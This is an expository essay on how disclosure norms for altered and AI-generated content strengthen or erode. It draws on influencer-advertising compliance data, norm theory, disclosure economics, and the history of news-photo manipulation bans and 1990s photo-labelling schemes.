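# How disclosure norms for machine-generated content harden or erode: the record of edited news photographs and the outlook for AI labels

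## What a disclosure norm is and how to tell whether it is getting stronger

A disclosure norm is a shared expectation that makers and publishers tell their audience when they have altered content or had a machine produce it. Some of these norms are written into a newspaper's ethics code, a journal's instructions to authors or a platform's terms of use, while others are unwritten trade habits. They are older than generative AI, since picture editors have argued over digitally altered news photographs since 1982 and advertisers have long had to mark paid messages as paid. Generative AI has changed the scale of the problem, because text, pictures, music and video that once needed a skilled person now cost very little to make. Publishers, platforms and legislators have responded with bans, labels and file records, but nobody yet knows how long these will last.

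### Forbid, label or record

A ban on altering content makes disclosure unnecessary for readers who trust the ban. News photographers and editors, for example, may not add anything to a picture or remove anything from it after it is taken, so these readers don't need a notice under each photograph.

A label informs the audience about content without changing it. The credit "photo illustration", which marks a published picture as constructed or altered, is a label. So is an AI label, a notice people can see or hear stating that someone made or changed the content with AI. Meta and YouTube both ask creators for such labels (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026, *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*). The system depends on creators volunteering a fact that may lose them money or respect.

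A provenance record is signed data attached to a file about how someone made and edited it. The best-known standard is C2PA, whose public name is Content Credentials. Software can check the signature, and both genuine photographs and synthetic images can have a record. But the record is lost if a service strips it on upload, so some developers also use a watermark, a machine-readable signal in the content itself that may survive.

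Labels have a weakness that bans don't, because an unlabelled picture looks the same whether its maker had nothing to declare or kept quiet. Once some content carries labels, people may also infer that the rest is genuine, which is known as implied authenticity. A label rule that only some people follow could then mislead them more than no rule at all. It is unclear how often this happens, and Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of news labels in which unlabelled misinformation gained no extra credibility.

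### Four measures

A disclosure norm has four features to check: its stated rule, the rate of compliance, the penalty for breaking it, and the people and kinds of content it covers. A norm hardens when its rule becomes clearer, compliance rises, or those in charge punish breaches more reliably. It erodes when compliance, punishment or coverage shrinks, even if the written rule stays the same. In the extreme case, erosion leads to tacit acceptance, where everyone knows about a practice, few people disclose it and nobody punishes it any more.

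Paid posts by social media influencers, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates, show why the written rule alone is a poor guide. In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) collected over 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands. They trained a classifier on the wording of openly sponsored posts and used it to look for undisclosed ones.

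| Measure | US influencer advertising on Twitter, 2014–2021 |
|---|---|
| Stated rule | The FTC applied its advertising rules to social media in 2015. By 2019 its guidelines named suitable hashtags and told influencers to put the disclosure in a prominent place. |
| Compliance | 96% of sponsored posts had no disclosure (82% on the lowest estimate), and the share fell only slightly over the period. |
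| Penalty | The FTC fined no influencer. It fined one brand, the tea and skincare seller Teami, $1 million. |
| Coverage | On paper, anyone paid to post about a brand. In practice, warning letters went only to the biggest names. |

The 96% figure depends on the assumption that hidden advertisements read like open ones, which Ershov and colleagues could not test directly. The lower figure is still very high, even though it comes from a classifier they deliberately biased against finding hidden advertising. Compliance was never good here, so it did not collapse from an earlier peak. But the rule survived and even grew stricter while almost nobody followed it. Anyone who had read only the FTC's guidelines would have concluded that the norm was hardening.

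Enforcement probably explains part of the gap. German courts have heard many cases about hidden influencer advertising, and Ershov and colleagues cite non-disclosure rates of 40% to 60% among German Instagram influencers, compared with 88% in a sample of 100 American ones. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2024), which covers a million posts by 400 creators in four countries, also links differences in disclosure to national law. These samples are small or hand-picked, so the size of the German advantage is uncertain.

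### Why people follow a norm, and why they stop

In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a rule as a social norm in a population when enough people know that it applies to a given kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others expect them to follow it and will possibly punish a breach (a normative expectation). Some people follow the rule only under threat of punishment, while others need only the expectation.

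A disclosure norm can exist while hardly anyone follows it, because people's preference for disclosing is conditional. They would disclose if they thought enough others did, but they keep quiet if they think others don't. People differ in how many others they consider enough, and each acts on an estimate of how many disclose, which may be wrong.

Bicchieri's remarks on private behaviour fit the case of a writer alone with a chatbot. Where nobody can observe compliance, people may endorse a norm in public and break it in private. She hypothesises that such norms may last longer than others because the breaches stay hidden, and may then decay very quickly once people learn how common the breaches are. If she is right, a survey or audit that exposes widespread non-disclosure could damage the norm it was meant to defend.

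With AI, the normative expectation is not settled either. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people short descriptions of reading and writing situations and asked whether the writer ought to disclose AI use. Readers thought disclosure necessary more often than writers did. When a writer let the AI take the lead, readers saw more need for disclosure, while writers saw less. Interviews with freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) found that some clients gave only "a general vibe" about AI before signing a contract and others never raised it. The empirical expectation matters here too. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists the prevalence of disclosure among the factors likely to sway a writer, on the reasoning that disclosure comes to seem unnecessary where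 few people do it.

Economists have asked when a self-interested seller would volunteer the truth. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a seller with closed boxes that hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie, and the buyer can count the apples afterwards for free. If the label promises "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore has a reason to disclose how many. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that any withheld fact is unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose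 everything.

Both results need strong assumptions. Grossman's buyers can verify every statement at no cost. Milgrom's buyer can also tell when the salesman is holding something back. Neither condition holds for most AI content, since a reader can rarely confirm that a person wrote an essay unaided, and cannot tell from an unlabeled essay whether the writer has withheld anything.

Another mismatch matters more for the design of labels. In Grossman's market, sellers with good news disclose it and the seller with an empty box can stay silent, whereas an AI label rule requires disclosure from the maker in the empty-box seller's position. If audiences prefer human work, the apple-box logic predicts that human makers will advertise their work as human, provided that they can prove it, and that silence will gradually come to mean "AI". Provenance records could supply the proof. Even then, the change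 may be slow. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple version of the game in the laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable facts and hid unfavourable ones, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

The third mechanism changes coverage by moving the boundary of what people think needs disclosing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call purplish dots blue. Warnings, instructions to be consistent and even payment did not remove the effect. It also appeared in one study when threatening faces became rarer, and in another when unethical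 research proposals did.

Machine-made content is becoming more common, so the reverse case is the relevant one for AI. Levari and colleagues tested it in one of their seven studies. When they made blue dots more frequent, people became less willing to call a borderline dot blue. By analogy, a reader who sees a lot of wholly synthetic video may stop counting an AI-cleaned background or an AI-polished paragraph as "AI content". The norm would then cover less content, even though no one had decided to narrow it.

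That extrapolates from coloured dots, so it needs some caution. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin*, reported a study of bodies that is closer to ordinary media. It found evidence that an excess of thin bodies changes what women judge to be a normal weight. But Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that research on visual search mostly finds the opposite, with people looking for a rare target becoming stricter about what counts and missing more targets. The direction of the shift evidently depends on the task, and scrolling past a picture is a different task from inspecting it for signs of AI.

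### When disclosure pays

A simple rule ties the mechanisms together. Let L be the label penalty, the loss of trust, attention or income that follows from disclosing AI use. Let p be the chance that someone exposes an undisclosed use, and S the cost to the maker if that happens. A maker who cares only about these costs discloses when

L < p × S.

L is usually above zero. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes research in which disclosure lowered trust across 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants.

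Suppose, with invented numbers, that L = 10 and S = 200. A maker does better to disclose when p is above 10/200, or 5%. If S falls to 50 because exposure no longer shocks anyone, the threshold rises to 10/50, or 20%. A maker who faces a 10% chance of exposure would have disclosed before but now will not, even though the label penalty and the chance of exposure have not changed.

The formal model by Wu and colleagues yields the same rule and helps show what S contains. In it, labelled AI work keeps a fraction f of its value v. Hidden AI work keeps all of v unless the platform detects it. If that happens, viewers mark it down to f × k × v, where k is a further discount for concealment, and the creator pays a fine. Comparing the two payoffs gives L = v(1 − f) and S = v(1 − fk) + the fine. S therefore includes the label penalty the creator tried to avoid, the extra distrust, and the fine. With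 Wu and colleagues' illustrative values (detection 60% of the time, k = 0.8) and no fine, creators gain from labelling only if their labelled work would keep more than about 77% of its value.

When fewer people disclose, S can fall, which leads still fewer to disclose. Hidden use looks like cheating if most people disclose. But if hardly anyone does, the person caught can fairly reply that everybody hides it, and an editor who punishes one contributor has to explain why the others weren't punished. Take the invented numbers again, with p fixed at 10%, and let S equal 200 times the share of makers who disclose. Makers are then better off disclosing only while more than half of them do. Above half, the norm draws in more makers. Below half, each maker who stops disclosing lowers S and gives the next one less reason to disclose. The same community, with the same tools and the same written rule,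 could end up with nearly everyone disclosing or hardly anyone.

The label penalty may also fall as AI use becomes ordinary, which would lower the threshold. If L dropped from 10 to 2 while S dropped from 200 to 50, the threshold would be 4%, slightly lower than at the start. So whether growing familiarity with AI weakens disclosure depends on which falls by a larger proportion, the penalty for admitting AI use or the penalty for hiding it.

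It also depends on who enforces the norm. Wu and colleagues find that a profit-seeking platform should set a high fine while AI content is of modest value, a moderate one as it improves, and none once it is good enough to crowd out human work. At that stage, better detection also lowers the platform's profit. The result comes from a simplified model of a platform that earns commission, and a newspaper with a reputation to protect would have different incentives. Still, it gives a reason to expect some enforcers to lose interest just as the amount of content that needs a label grows.

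### Three possible outcomes

AI labels could become stable. This would mean that the rule stayed in force, most makers who ought to disclose did so, breaches had consequences that makers could foresee, and the rule still applied beyond a few extreme cases such as faked videos of politicians.

Norms for disclosing AI-generated content could weaken until people tacitly accept its undisclosed use. The written rule might well remain, as it did for influencers on Twitter, so evidence of the weakening would have to come from compliance and penalties.

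The norm could also split, holding in curated spaces and failing in open ones. A curated space is an outlet where an editor, jury or shop chooses what appears and answers for it. An open space is a service where anyone can publish without prior selection. The decision rule makes a split plausible because an editor can ask for raw files or drafts, which raises p, and can drop a contributor for good, which raises S, while an anonymous account that loses its followers can start again the next day. Bicchieri's definition also allows for a split, because she defines a norm relative to a population, and the same rule can be a norm in one population and ignored in another. In its early years, a split would be hard to tell from a general fade that had reached the open spaces first. In a split, compliance in curated spaces would hold up even after it had fallen in open ones.

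## How news photography came to forbid adding or removing anything

News photography, where editors choose what is published, has dealt with digital alteration for more than forty years. Magazines and newspapers got image-editing machines in the early 1980s, before editors had agreed how to use them, and some editors used them to alter news pictures. In the early 1990s two leading American organisations put the ban on alteration in writing, and by 2003 breaking it could end a career.

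### Hand retouching and the first machines

The ban is much younger than photography. Photographers staged scenes from the 1850s onward, and newsrooms once commonly retouched pictures by hand, as Lasica wrote in *Photographs that lie* (1989). Darkroom workers could also put a politician's head on another body or delete an official who had fallen from favour, according to Campbell's *The Integrity of the Image* (2014). This work took skill and many hours. By the late 1980s, Lasica reported, most newspapers forbade retouching a news photograph and treated faking one as grounds for dismissal. Journalists had developed these rules for photographs altered by hand.

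Scitex made the best-known of the new machines. A scanner broke a picture into millions of dots and stored them as digital code, which an operator could then rearrange, copy or recolour. The Ryerson Review of Journalism described the process as a replacement for the retoucher's art. Each system cost between $300,000 and $2 million, so only large publishers had one. Lasica found that they bought it mainly to save money, because they could prepare a picture and send it by satellite to a distant printing plant without making a print, but it also let them change the picture's content. Lasica quotes Jan Adkins, an art director at *National Geographic*, who admitted that the staff at first altered pictures largely because they could, for example by removing a soda can from a park scene.

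### The alterations of the 1980s

*National Geographic* had already made a more conspicuous change to a photograph for its February 1982 cover. Gordon Gahan's picture of a camel train in front of the Pyramids of Giza was horizontal and the cover was vertical, so staff moved two of the pyramids closer together. The magazine didn't tell its readers, and the Hoax Museum's *The Case of the Moving Pyramids* suggests that nobody might have noticed if Gahan had not complained.

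The magazine's editor, Wilbur Garrett, defended the cover by saying that the change was no falsification and only established a new point of view, as though the photographer had moved a few feet to one side. The critic Fred Ritchin reported this defence in the *New York Times* in 1984, and the Bronx Documentary Center's *Gordon Gahan* quotes the passage. The argument has some merit, because a photographer who really had walked a few feet would have broken no rule, and readers learned nothing false about Egypt that mattered much. But it makes the acceptability of a change depend on how much the change misleads, and the person who wants the change usually judges that. The journalism professor Sheila Reaves, whom the Hoax Museum quotes, thought that moving something so enormous made people realise that an editor could also move a shoulder or a smile.

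Gahan had also paid the camel riders to pass in front of him again. That attracted much less attention, although it arguably changed the scene more than the digital edit did. The outrage was about the editing, which is also the focus of the later ban on alteration. Staging has separate rules.

Newspapers also altered photographs. The *Orange County Register* in California won a Pulitzer Prize for its photographs of the 1984 Summer Olympics, and Lasica reports that the paper had turned the sky a smog-free blue in every outdoor picture from the Games. At the *Asbury Park Press* in New Jersey, an editor removed a man from the middle of a news photograph and filled the gap by copying part of the wall beside him, a technique called "cloning". The paper responded with a written policy against electronic tampering with news photographs. The Hoax Museum's *The Disappearing Coke Can* recounts how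 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* erased a can of Diet Coke from a front-page picture of a man celebrating his Pulitzer Prize for news photography.

In all these cases the publication, not the photographer, altered the picture. The people who would have had to enforce a rule were the same people it needed to restrain, which helps to explain why publications first responded by writing policies and expressing regret. Tom Kennedy, who became *National Geographic*'s director of photography in 1987, called the pyramid cover a mistake that the magazine would not repeat. Decades later the magazine's editor still felt obliged to bring it up, and wrote in *How We Spot Altered Pictures* (Goldberg, 2016) that the magazine had deserved the outcry.

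### The rules of 1990

The Associated Press, the American news agency, moved its picture desks to digital processing in 1990. Its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, issued a policy for staff worldwide, which Nieman Reports reprinted. The policy's central sentence is "The content of a photograph will NEVER be changed or manipulated in any way." Staff may still crop, tone in black and white, and "dodge" (lighten) or "burn" (darken) parts of a picture. They may retouch only to remove ordinary scratches and dust. Colour correction should be minimal, and the caption must mention any abnormal colour or tone, so the policy requires some disclosure as well as banning manipulation. Anyone in doubt must ask a senior editor.

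The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), the American professional body, approved a statement of principle in November 1990, revised it in July 1991 and added it to its bylaws in June 1995, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*. The statement, as worded in the NPPA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, contains two tests. It is wrong to alter content in a way "that deceives the public", and altering editorial content "in any degree" is a breach. Garrett could have argued that his cover passed the first test, which depends on the effect on readers, but it plainly fails the second, which depends only on whether the content was altered. In later enforcement, editors relied on the second test.

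Both organisations based their limits on darkroom practice. AP listed the permitted techniques by their old names and said that the questions might be new but the answers came "from old values". The version of the NPPA code published by Poynter (2002), a journalism training institute, forbids deceptive alteration "electronically or in the darkroom". Photographers trained on film already knew roughly what the rule meant, and nobody had to rewrite it each time new software came out. AP reissued its policy in 2003, saying it was as valid as in 1990.

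Other newsrooms borrowed AP's wording. Consumer Reports' *Photo Manipulation Policies*, a collection of 38, includes policies from the *Journal News* in New York and the *York Daily Record* in Pennsylvania that repeat AP's sentences almost unchanged. The *New York Times* allowed only small adjustments of colour and tone "analogous to" dodging and burning. The *Washington Post* said its staff could not remove even an awkwardly placed hand or tree limb from a news photograph.

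Campbell points out a weakness in the comparison with the darkroom, which is that a skilled printer could fake almost anything there. "Darkroom techniques" therefore meant the techniques that respectable news photographers had used, rather than everything the equipment allowed. Campbell adds that software must process a digital camera's data into a picture, so there is no untouched original equivalent to a negative. These problems mostly affect toning, which photographers and contest juries later fought over. They make little difference to the rule against adding or removing objects, because covering a man with a piece of wall breaks that rule under any interpretation.

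Most of the codes made an exception for photo illustrations, usually provided the paper labelled them. But several editors did not think a label made an altered news picture acceptable. The *Washington Post*'s policy was not to use any image that needed a caption to explain that its content was not real. That put the American press at odds with the people who proposed in the 1990s to allow altered pictures and mark them.

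### Three dismissals

On 31 March 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page photograph of a British soldier directing Iraqi civilians to take cover near Basra. According to the paper's *Editor's Note*, staff photographer Brian Walski had combined two frames taken moments apart on his computer to improve the composition. Two other papers in the same company also published the picture. At one of them, the *Hartford Courant*, picture editor Thom McGuire had looked through about 500 photographs that Sunday night and liked this one enough to run it across six columns.

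According to Poynter (2003), a *Courant* employee looking through pictures for a friend noticed what looked like duplication. McGuire magnified the image by about 600 percent, saw that some civilians in the background appeared twice, and called the *Los Angeles Times*. When that paper's director of photography reached Walski by satellite phone, Walski admitted what he had done and lost his job. He told a colleague who met him in Kuwait that he had "no cameras, no car, nothing." After his admission, the *Times* published the composite next to the two real frames.

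Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelancer, had worked for Reuters since 1993. In August 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah, he sent a picture of Beirut after an air strike in which cloning had thickened the smoke. In a second picture, cloning had turned one flare dropped by an Israeli jet into three. The blog Little Green Footballs questioned the smoke, and a Reuters photographer in Canada read the post and alerted his editors, according to Pinsent Masons' *Reuters reacts to doctored photos*. Hajj denied deliberately manipulating the first picture, saying he had been trying to remove dust marks, and denied altering the second at all.

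Picture editors at British newspapers told Press Gazette that the changes were crude and easy to spot. EPUK's *Reuters reveal fallout of Hajj controversy* (2007) reports that Reuters missed them partly because, to get pictures out faster, it had let photographers skip the Beirut desk and file straight to the global one. The agency dropped Hajj and withdrew all 920 of his photographs from sale. Reuters (2007) announced that it had also dismissed a supervisor, its chief photographer for the Middle East, over his handling of the case.

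Reuters' editor-in-chief, David Schlesinger, told The Independent that such changes had always been "explicitly a sacking offence". The agency's new code made the ban more detailed, forbidding Photoshop's cloning, healing and brush tools except to remove sensor dust. In a December 2006 speech quoted in Little Green Footballs' *Reuters CEO on Adnan Hajj Scandal*, the agency's chief executive, Tom Glocer, said that photographers had to sign the rules or lose their work. He also said that Reuters was working with Adobe and Canon to develop a permanent log of changes inside each image file, an idea that closely resembles today's provenance records.

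The third case had the least at stake for readers. In September 2013 Narciso Contreras, a Mexican freelancer working for AP, photographed a Syrian rebel ducking for cover. A colleague's video camera lay on the ground in the lower left corner of the frame, and Contreras cloned background over it because he thought it might distract viewers. Nobody caught the edit, but he told his editors himself some months later, according to the Associated Press' *AP severs ties with photographer who altered work* (2014). AP reviewed the 494 photographs of his that it had distributed, compared them with the original files where it could, and found no other alteration.

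AP still ended its relationship with Contreras for good and removed his work from its public archive, even though he had shared in the agency's Pulitzer Prize the year before. Its director of photography, Santiago Lyon, accepted that the altered corner of the picture had little news importance. By then the agency's code said that "No element should be digitally added to or subtracted from any photograph", as Colford quotes it in *AP reacts to alteration of photo*. Between the cases of Garrett's pyramids and Contreras's photograph, editors had gone from asking whether a picture misled anyone to asking whether anything in it had been changed. The newer test is harsher but much easier to apply consistently, because an editor does not have to guess at a photographer's motives or judge how much the altered detail matters.

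### How often photographers broke the rule

The dismissals indicate the penalty for altering a picture, but they are poor evidence of how often photographers complied, because none of the three cases began with a routine check by the desk that received the picture. An employee of another paper happened to notice Walski's alteration, a blogger became suspicious of Hajj's, and Contreras confessed. Walski and Hajj had also left visibly repeated shapes in their pictures, and the careful removal of one small object would have been harder to detect.

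Allan Detrich of the *Toledo Blade* in Ohio was such a photographer for years. In March 2007 he erased a pair of legs from behind a banner in a picture taken at a college baseball game. Photographers from other papers had stood close by, and their pictures showed the legs. When the *Blade* reviewed the 947 photographs he had submitted that year, it found he had doctored 79, or about 8%. He had removed people, wires and light switches, and had added a hockey puck to one sports picture and a basketball to another. *Distorted Picture* (Ricchiardi, 2007) reports that his alterations went back to 2002. He resigned, and his editor said the paper would otherwise have fired him.

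One man's habits cannot show how common violations were, and Ricchiardi found no statistics on how many photographers broke the rule. She describes a 2007 NPPA ethics session at which a speaker asked an audience of about 50 photographers and photo managers whether they believed they had ever worked with peers who routinely crossed ethical lines. Nearly all of them raised their hands. The question covered whole careers and presumably more than cloning, and several people may have had the same colleague in mind, so the true rate could still be low. But the response is some evidence against the view that the dismissals caught most offenders.

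Detection software was of little help to editors at that stage. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, tested his program on old pictures that AP knew had been altered, and it missed only one. But AP was receiving 2,000 to 3,000 pictures a day, and Lyon said the process would have to be almost instant to be useful.

In the decision rule p × S, the chance of exposure (p) was probably small, but the penalty (S) was very large. A photographer could lose a job, a reputation and an entire archive over one picture. Walski blamed an exhausting day and Contreras a moment of stress, and neither sounds like someone who had calculated the odds, though in theory such a penalty should deter even minor edits. The penalties may have done more to show everyone else that the rule was serious than to deter edits like theirs.

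### A consensus that few had written down

The American codes provide little evidence about the rules in other countries. In 2014 World Press Photo, the Amsterdam foundation that runs the best-known international contest for news photographs, commissioned the researcher David Campbell to find out what media organisations in different countries allowed. He approached 95 people in 19 countries, among them directors of photography, senior photo editors, agency staff and forensic experts. Forty-five of them, in 15 countries, gave interviews or sent information. Campbell also collected written codes of ethics.

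His main finding was a "de facto global consensus". All the respondents considered it unacceptable to add or remove content in a news or documentary picture. They accepted "minor" adjustments of tone and colour and rejected "excessive" ones, but none of them could say where one became the other. Most treated sports and nature photographs like news, while fashion photographs had no policies and few limits.

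Few of these organisations had put the rule in writing. Formal policies were most common in North America, and respondents elsewhere supplied only two. Campbell found that even in North America and Europe, more organisations relied on convention than on a written code. Editors depended on the long-standing culture of a photo department or on the convictions of whoever ran it. Newspapers also generally trusted that an agency's pictures were sound, and only one organisation in the study, Agence France-Presse, ran forensic software in-house.

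Influencers on Twitter rarely complied with their written rule. These picture editors had little in writing, but they evidently had the expectations that make a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. The drawback of an unwritten rule is that outsiders cannot look it up, and a freelancer who works for several clients has to infer it.

The sample has limits, and Campbell says his conclusion depends on the number of responses. Forty-five people in 15 countries is an average of three per country, too few to describe any national press. He chose the 19 countries that had sent the most entrants to that year's World Press Photo contest, so photographers there already cared about an international jury's opinion. Nobody responded from Spain, South Africa, Kenya or Mexico. Over half of the people he approached gave no information, and editors with lax standards had an obvious reason not to answer. The organisation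 asking the questions also disqualified altered pictures from its own contest.

More importantly, Campbell asked editors what they permitted, not what their photographers did. An editor at the *Toledo Blade* in 2006 would no doubt have told him sincerely that the paper never altered news pictures. The uniformity of the answers is hard to explain without a shared rule, so the study is decent evidence that prominent news organisations had one, but it can't show how well photographers complied.

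### Did photographs stop counting as evidence?

Many people in the trade had expected far worse. Lasica wrote that the 1980s were becoming the last decade in which photographs could be considered "evidence of anything". George Wedding, director of photography at the *Sacramento Bee*, told him that in three or four years photographs might no longer be a record of fact. In 1990 the critic Andy Grundberg predicted in the *New York Times* that readers would probably come to see news pictures more as illustrations than as reportage, because they would know they could not tell a genuine one from a fake.

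Their technical forecasts were good. Lasica expected hand-held digital cameras to be on sale within a decade and editing tools to spread as they got cheaper. When he wrote, the capabilities of the million-dollar Scitex were already becoming available on an $8,000 personal computer, and by 2007 Photoshop cost about $650.

The social forecast was much less accurate. On Wedding's timetable, photographs should have lost their standing by about 1993. Ten years later, the *Los Angeles Times* treated a composite that barely changed the story as a betrayal of its readers, which would make no sense if readers had regarded front-page photographs as illustrations. In 2011, Lyon told an audience at MIT that many people still assumed pictures don't lie (Nieman Lab, 2011). The philosopher Patrick Maynard, responding to a well-known book that had announced a "post-photographic era", saw no more evidence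 that computers had changed how people look at photographs than that earlier artistic movements had. His *Hands on Digital* compares being "post-photo" to being "post-painting".

A weaker version of the prediction may be right. Ricchiardi thought in 2007 that events had made Grundberg's words more credible, and John Long, who chaired the NPPA's ethics committee, told her that the public was losing faith in photojournalists. Some *Toledo Blade* readers asked what was wrong with altering a newspaper photograph. These impressions from people in the trade and a few letters to one paper show that doubt existed, but not how much it had grown since 1982.

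Photographs were never especially hard for a skilled printer to fake, so people must have believed them partly because of who published them. The forecasters seem to have assumed that people believed them because they were hard to fake. The ban gave readers more reason to trust publishers, who now had a definite rule to promise and a visible way to punish anyone who broke it. *National Geographic* now asks photographers on assignment for their raw camera files, much as it asks writers for their notes, and questions them closely when no raw file exists. Its director of photography, Sarah Leen, told Goldberg that even experts cannot always recognise a fake without a lot of forensic work, and the magazine unknowingly published a doctored picture from a contributor in 2010. Photographs may also have kept their standing because most photographers had little reason to alter them, or because readers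 rarely heard about the alterations that were discovered. The surviving evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Pictures made outside newsrooms carried no such promise, and no editor could fire the people who faked them. In February 2004 a picture of the presidential candidate John Kerry beside the actress Jane Fonda at a 1971 anti-war rally spread across the internet. Someone had merged two photographs taken a year apart and added a false AP credit line. The forger evidently thought that the agency's name still made a picture more believable.

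## The 1990s attempt to label altered photographs

While American news organisations were forbidding changes to news photographs, other journalists proposed letting publications run altered pictures if they marked them. Between 1988 and 1998, groups in Finland, Norway, the United States and Britain each devised a mark. Their schemes are the closest precedent for AI labels, because they too relied on publishers to disclose changes that readers could not see.

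### A symbol in Norway and a letter in Finland

Norway put its label for altered photographs in the national press code, which the Norwegian Press Association first adopted in 1936. Clause 4.10 of Norsk Presseforbund's *Vær Varsom-plakaten* (1990) required journalists to avoid any manipulation that changed a picture's character and gave a false impression. If a montage was defensible, for example as an illustration, they had to mark it with a shared symbol, "Montasje".

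Boyle (1992) gave Americans a looser version of this rule in *Standards for Photography's Cutting Edge*. He wrote that Norway's press council required the logo on altered photographs in general, and gave the digital removal of a soda can as an example. But under the clause's wording, the symbol did not excuse a misleading news picture.

*Muokkausta ja manipulaatiota* (Mäenpää, 2008), a study of picture editing in the Finnish press, summarises the Norwegian code of November 2005, which no longer required editors to print a particular symbol with manipulated pictures. The code allowed such pictures only as illustrations, and only if they were obviously montages.

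In 2013 the journalist Dag Bæverfjord complained to Norway's press council about a picture in the regional newspaper *Agderposten*. The photographer had used Photoshop to streak the view through a bus's windows, so that the bus seemed to be moving when it was standing at the station. Pressens Faglige Utvalg's *PFU-sak nr. 322/13* (2014) records Bæverfjord's claim that Norwegian media had considered labelling montages about 20 years earlier, but that only a few had done so and the practice had quickly died out. He had a reason to play the practice down, because he was arguing that a label would not have been enough, but the symbol's disappearance from the code supports his account.

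The council found against the newspaper by five votes to two. In Pressens Faglige Utvalg's *Sak nr. 322/13* (2014), the majority held that nobody should add elements to a documentary photograph or remove them, and that even a label would not have made this one acceptable. The two dissenters saw no breach, but thought marking such pictures as "montage" or "post-processed" would be good practice. Most of the council had by then come very close to the American ban on alteration.

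Finland's newspaper publishers had recommended an even simpler mark in 1988, the letter M beside a manipulated picture. Mäenpää found that it never became common. In 1993 the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* illustrated a court case by joining separate photographs of the prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and did not disclose that it had combined them.

### Seven labels in New York

In the autumn of 1991 a new programme on copyright and technology at New York University (NYU) appointed a committee to draft labelling guidelines. The committee's five members were Richard Weisgrau, who ran the American Society of Magazine Photographers (ASMP), the picture editors Mark Bussell of the *New York Times* and Guy Cooper of *Newsweek*, the Magnum photographer Susan Meiselas, and Fred Ritchin, who taught photography at NYU and had written in 1984 about the *National Geographic* pyramids. They proposed seven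 voluntary labels, which Boyle listed.

| Proposed label | Pictures it covered |
|---|---|
| Photo-reportage | Unaltered shots |
| Photo-portrait | Posed shots |
| Photo-illustration | Shots in which someone had arranged the elements |
| Photo-opportunity | Shots taken under imposed restrictions, such as those at the White House |
| Retouched | Photographs with cosmetic changes, such as airbrushed pores |
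| Composite | Photographs with objects added or removed |
| Computer-generated image | Digital illustrations made without photographs |

Four of these labels describe what happened in front of the camera, and three describe what happened afterwards. The scheme therefore covered staging, which the ban on alteration left to other rules. But a posed portrait with airbrushed skin would seem to need two labels. The committee exempted ordinary darkroom work such as cropping, dodging and burning, as well as "flopping" a negative, which prints the scene as a mirror image. In Mäenpää's 2007 survey of Finnish picture professionals, however, 68% of those at newspapers said their paper never mirrored a news or reportage photograph.

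About 90 photographers, editors and media executives discussed the proposal at NYU in June 1992. Weisgrau and Ritchin said most agreed that altered pictures needed labels, especially if someone had added or removed objects. The participants disagreed about the committee's definitions and about whether every photograph should have a label, even one with little or no alteration.

The second dispute is still relevant to AI labels. If only altered pictures need a label, readers can't tell whether an unlabelled picture is unaltered or should have been labelled. Requiring a label on every picture makes any omission visible, but somebody then has to classify every photograph in every issue. Michael Morse of the NPPA supported labelling but doubted that readers would learn the distinctions without a heavy publicity campaign.

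### One icon and its opposite

Ritchin's group then simplified the scheme. The NUJ London Freelance Branch's *If you Mac it, mark it* says the group started with twelve categories, perhaps counting from a different draft, and settled on two. The first was genuine photographs, which could include colour-balanced ones, and the second was everything else, which publishers should mark if there was any doubt about a picture's status. This left publishers to judge whether readers might be misled, as *National Geographic*'s editor had done with the pyramids.

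Ritchin developed the mark, the "not-a-lens" icon, in 1994. It was a circle inside a square with a line through it. Without the line, it told readers that a photograph was unmanipulated. Ritchin told Estes (2019), in *Reframe*, that he was never against manipulation and only wanted readers to know what they were looking at. He thought of the edge of a photograph as a pair of quotation marks. A writer can't change the words inside a quotation without telling the reader, and Ritchin wanted the same rule for pictures.

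In 1994 the Digital Media Working Group of Britain's National Union of Journalists (NUJ) proposed three categories of photograph (genuine, retouched and composite) before its members learned of Ritchin's group. In October 1996 the union's delegates voted to campaign for a small symbol inside every digitally manipulated photograph in newspapers and magazines, beginning with the union's own publications. The NUJ London Freelance Branch's *If you Mac it, mark it!* has the campaign's slogan as its title, a reference to the Apple Macs on which people edited pictures. In February 1998 delegates added a clause to the union's code of conduct that forbade journalists from knowingly allowing a manipulated photograph into print or on air unless it was "clearly labelled as such". They exempted the usual darkroom adjustments and obvious masking for legal or safety reasons.

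The union had plenty of examples of altered photographs. The London *Evening Standard* had removed a beer bottle from a picture of the Labour politician John Prescott to fit a caption calling him a champagne socialist. In 1997 the *Mirror* moved Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed closer together in a picture, which the NUJ London Freelance Branch complained about in *This is a picture* (1997).

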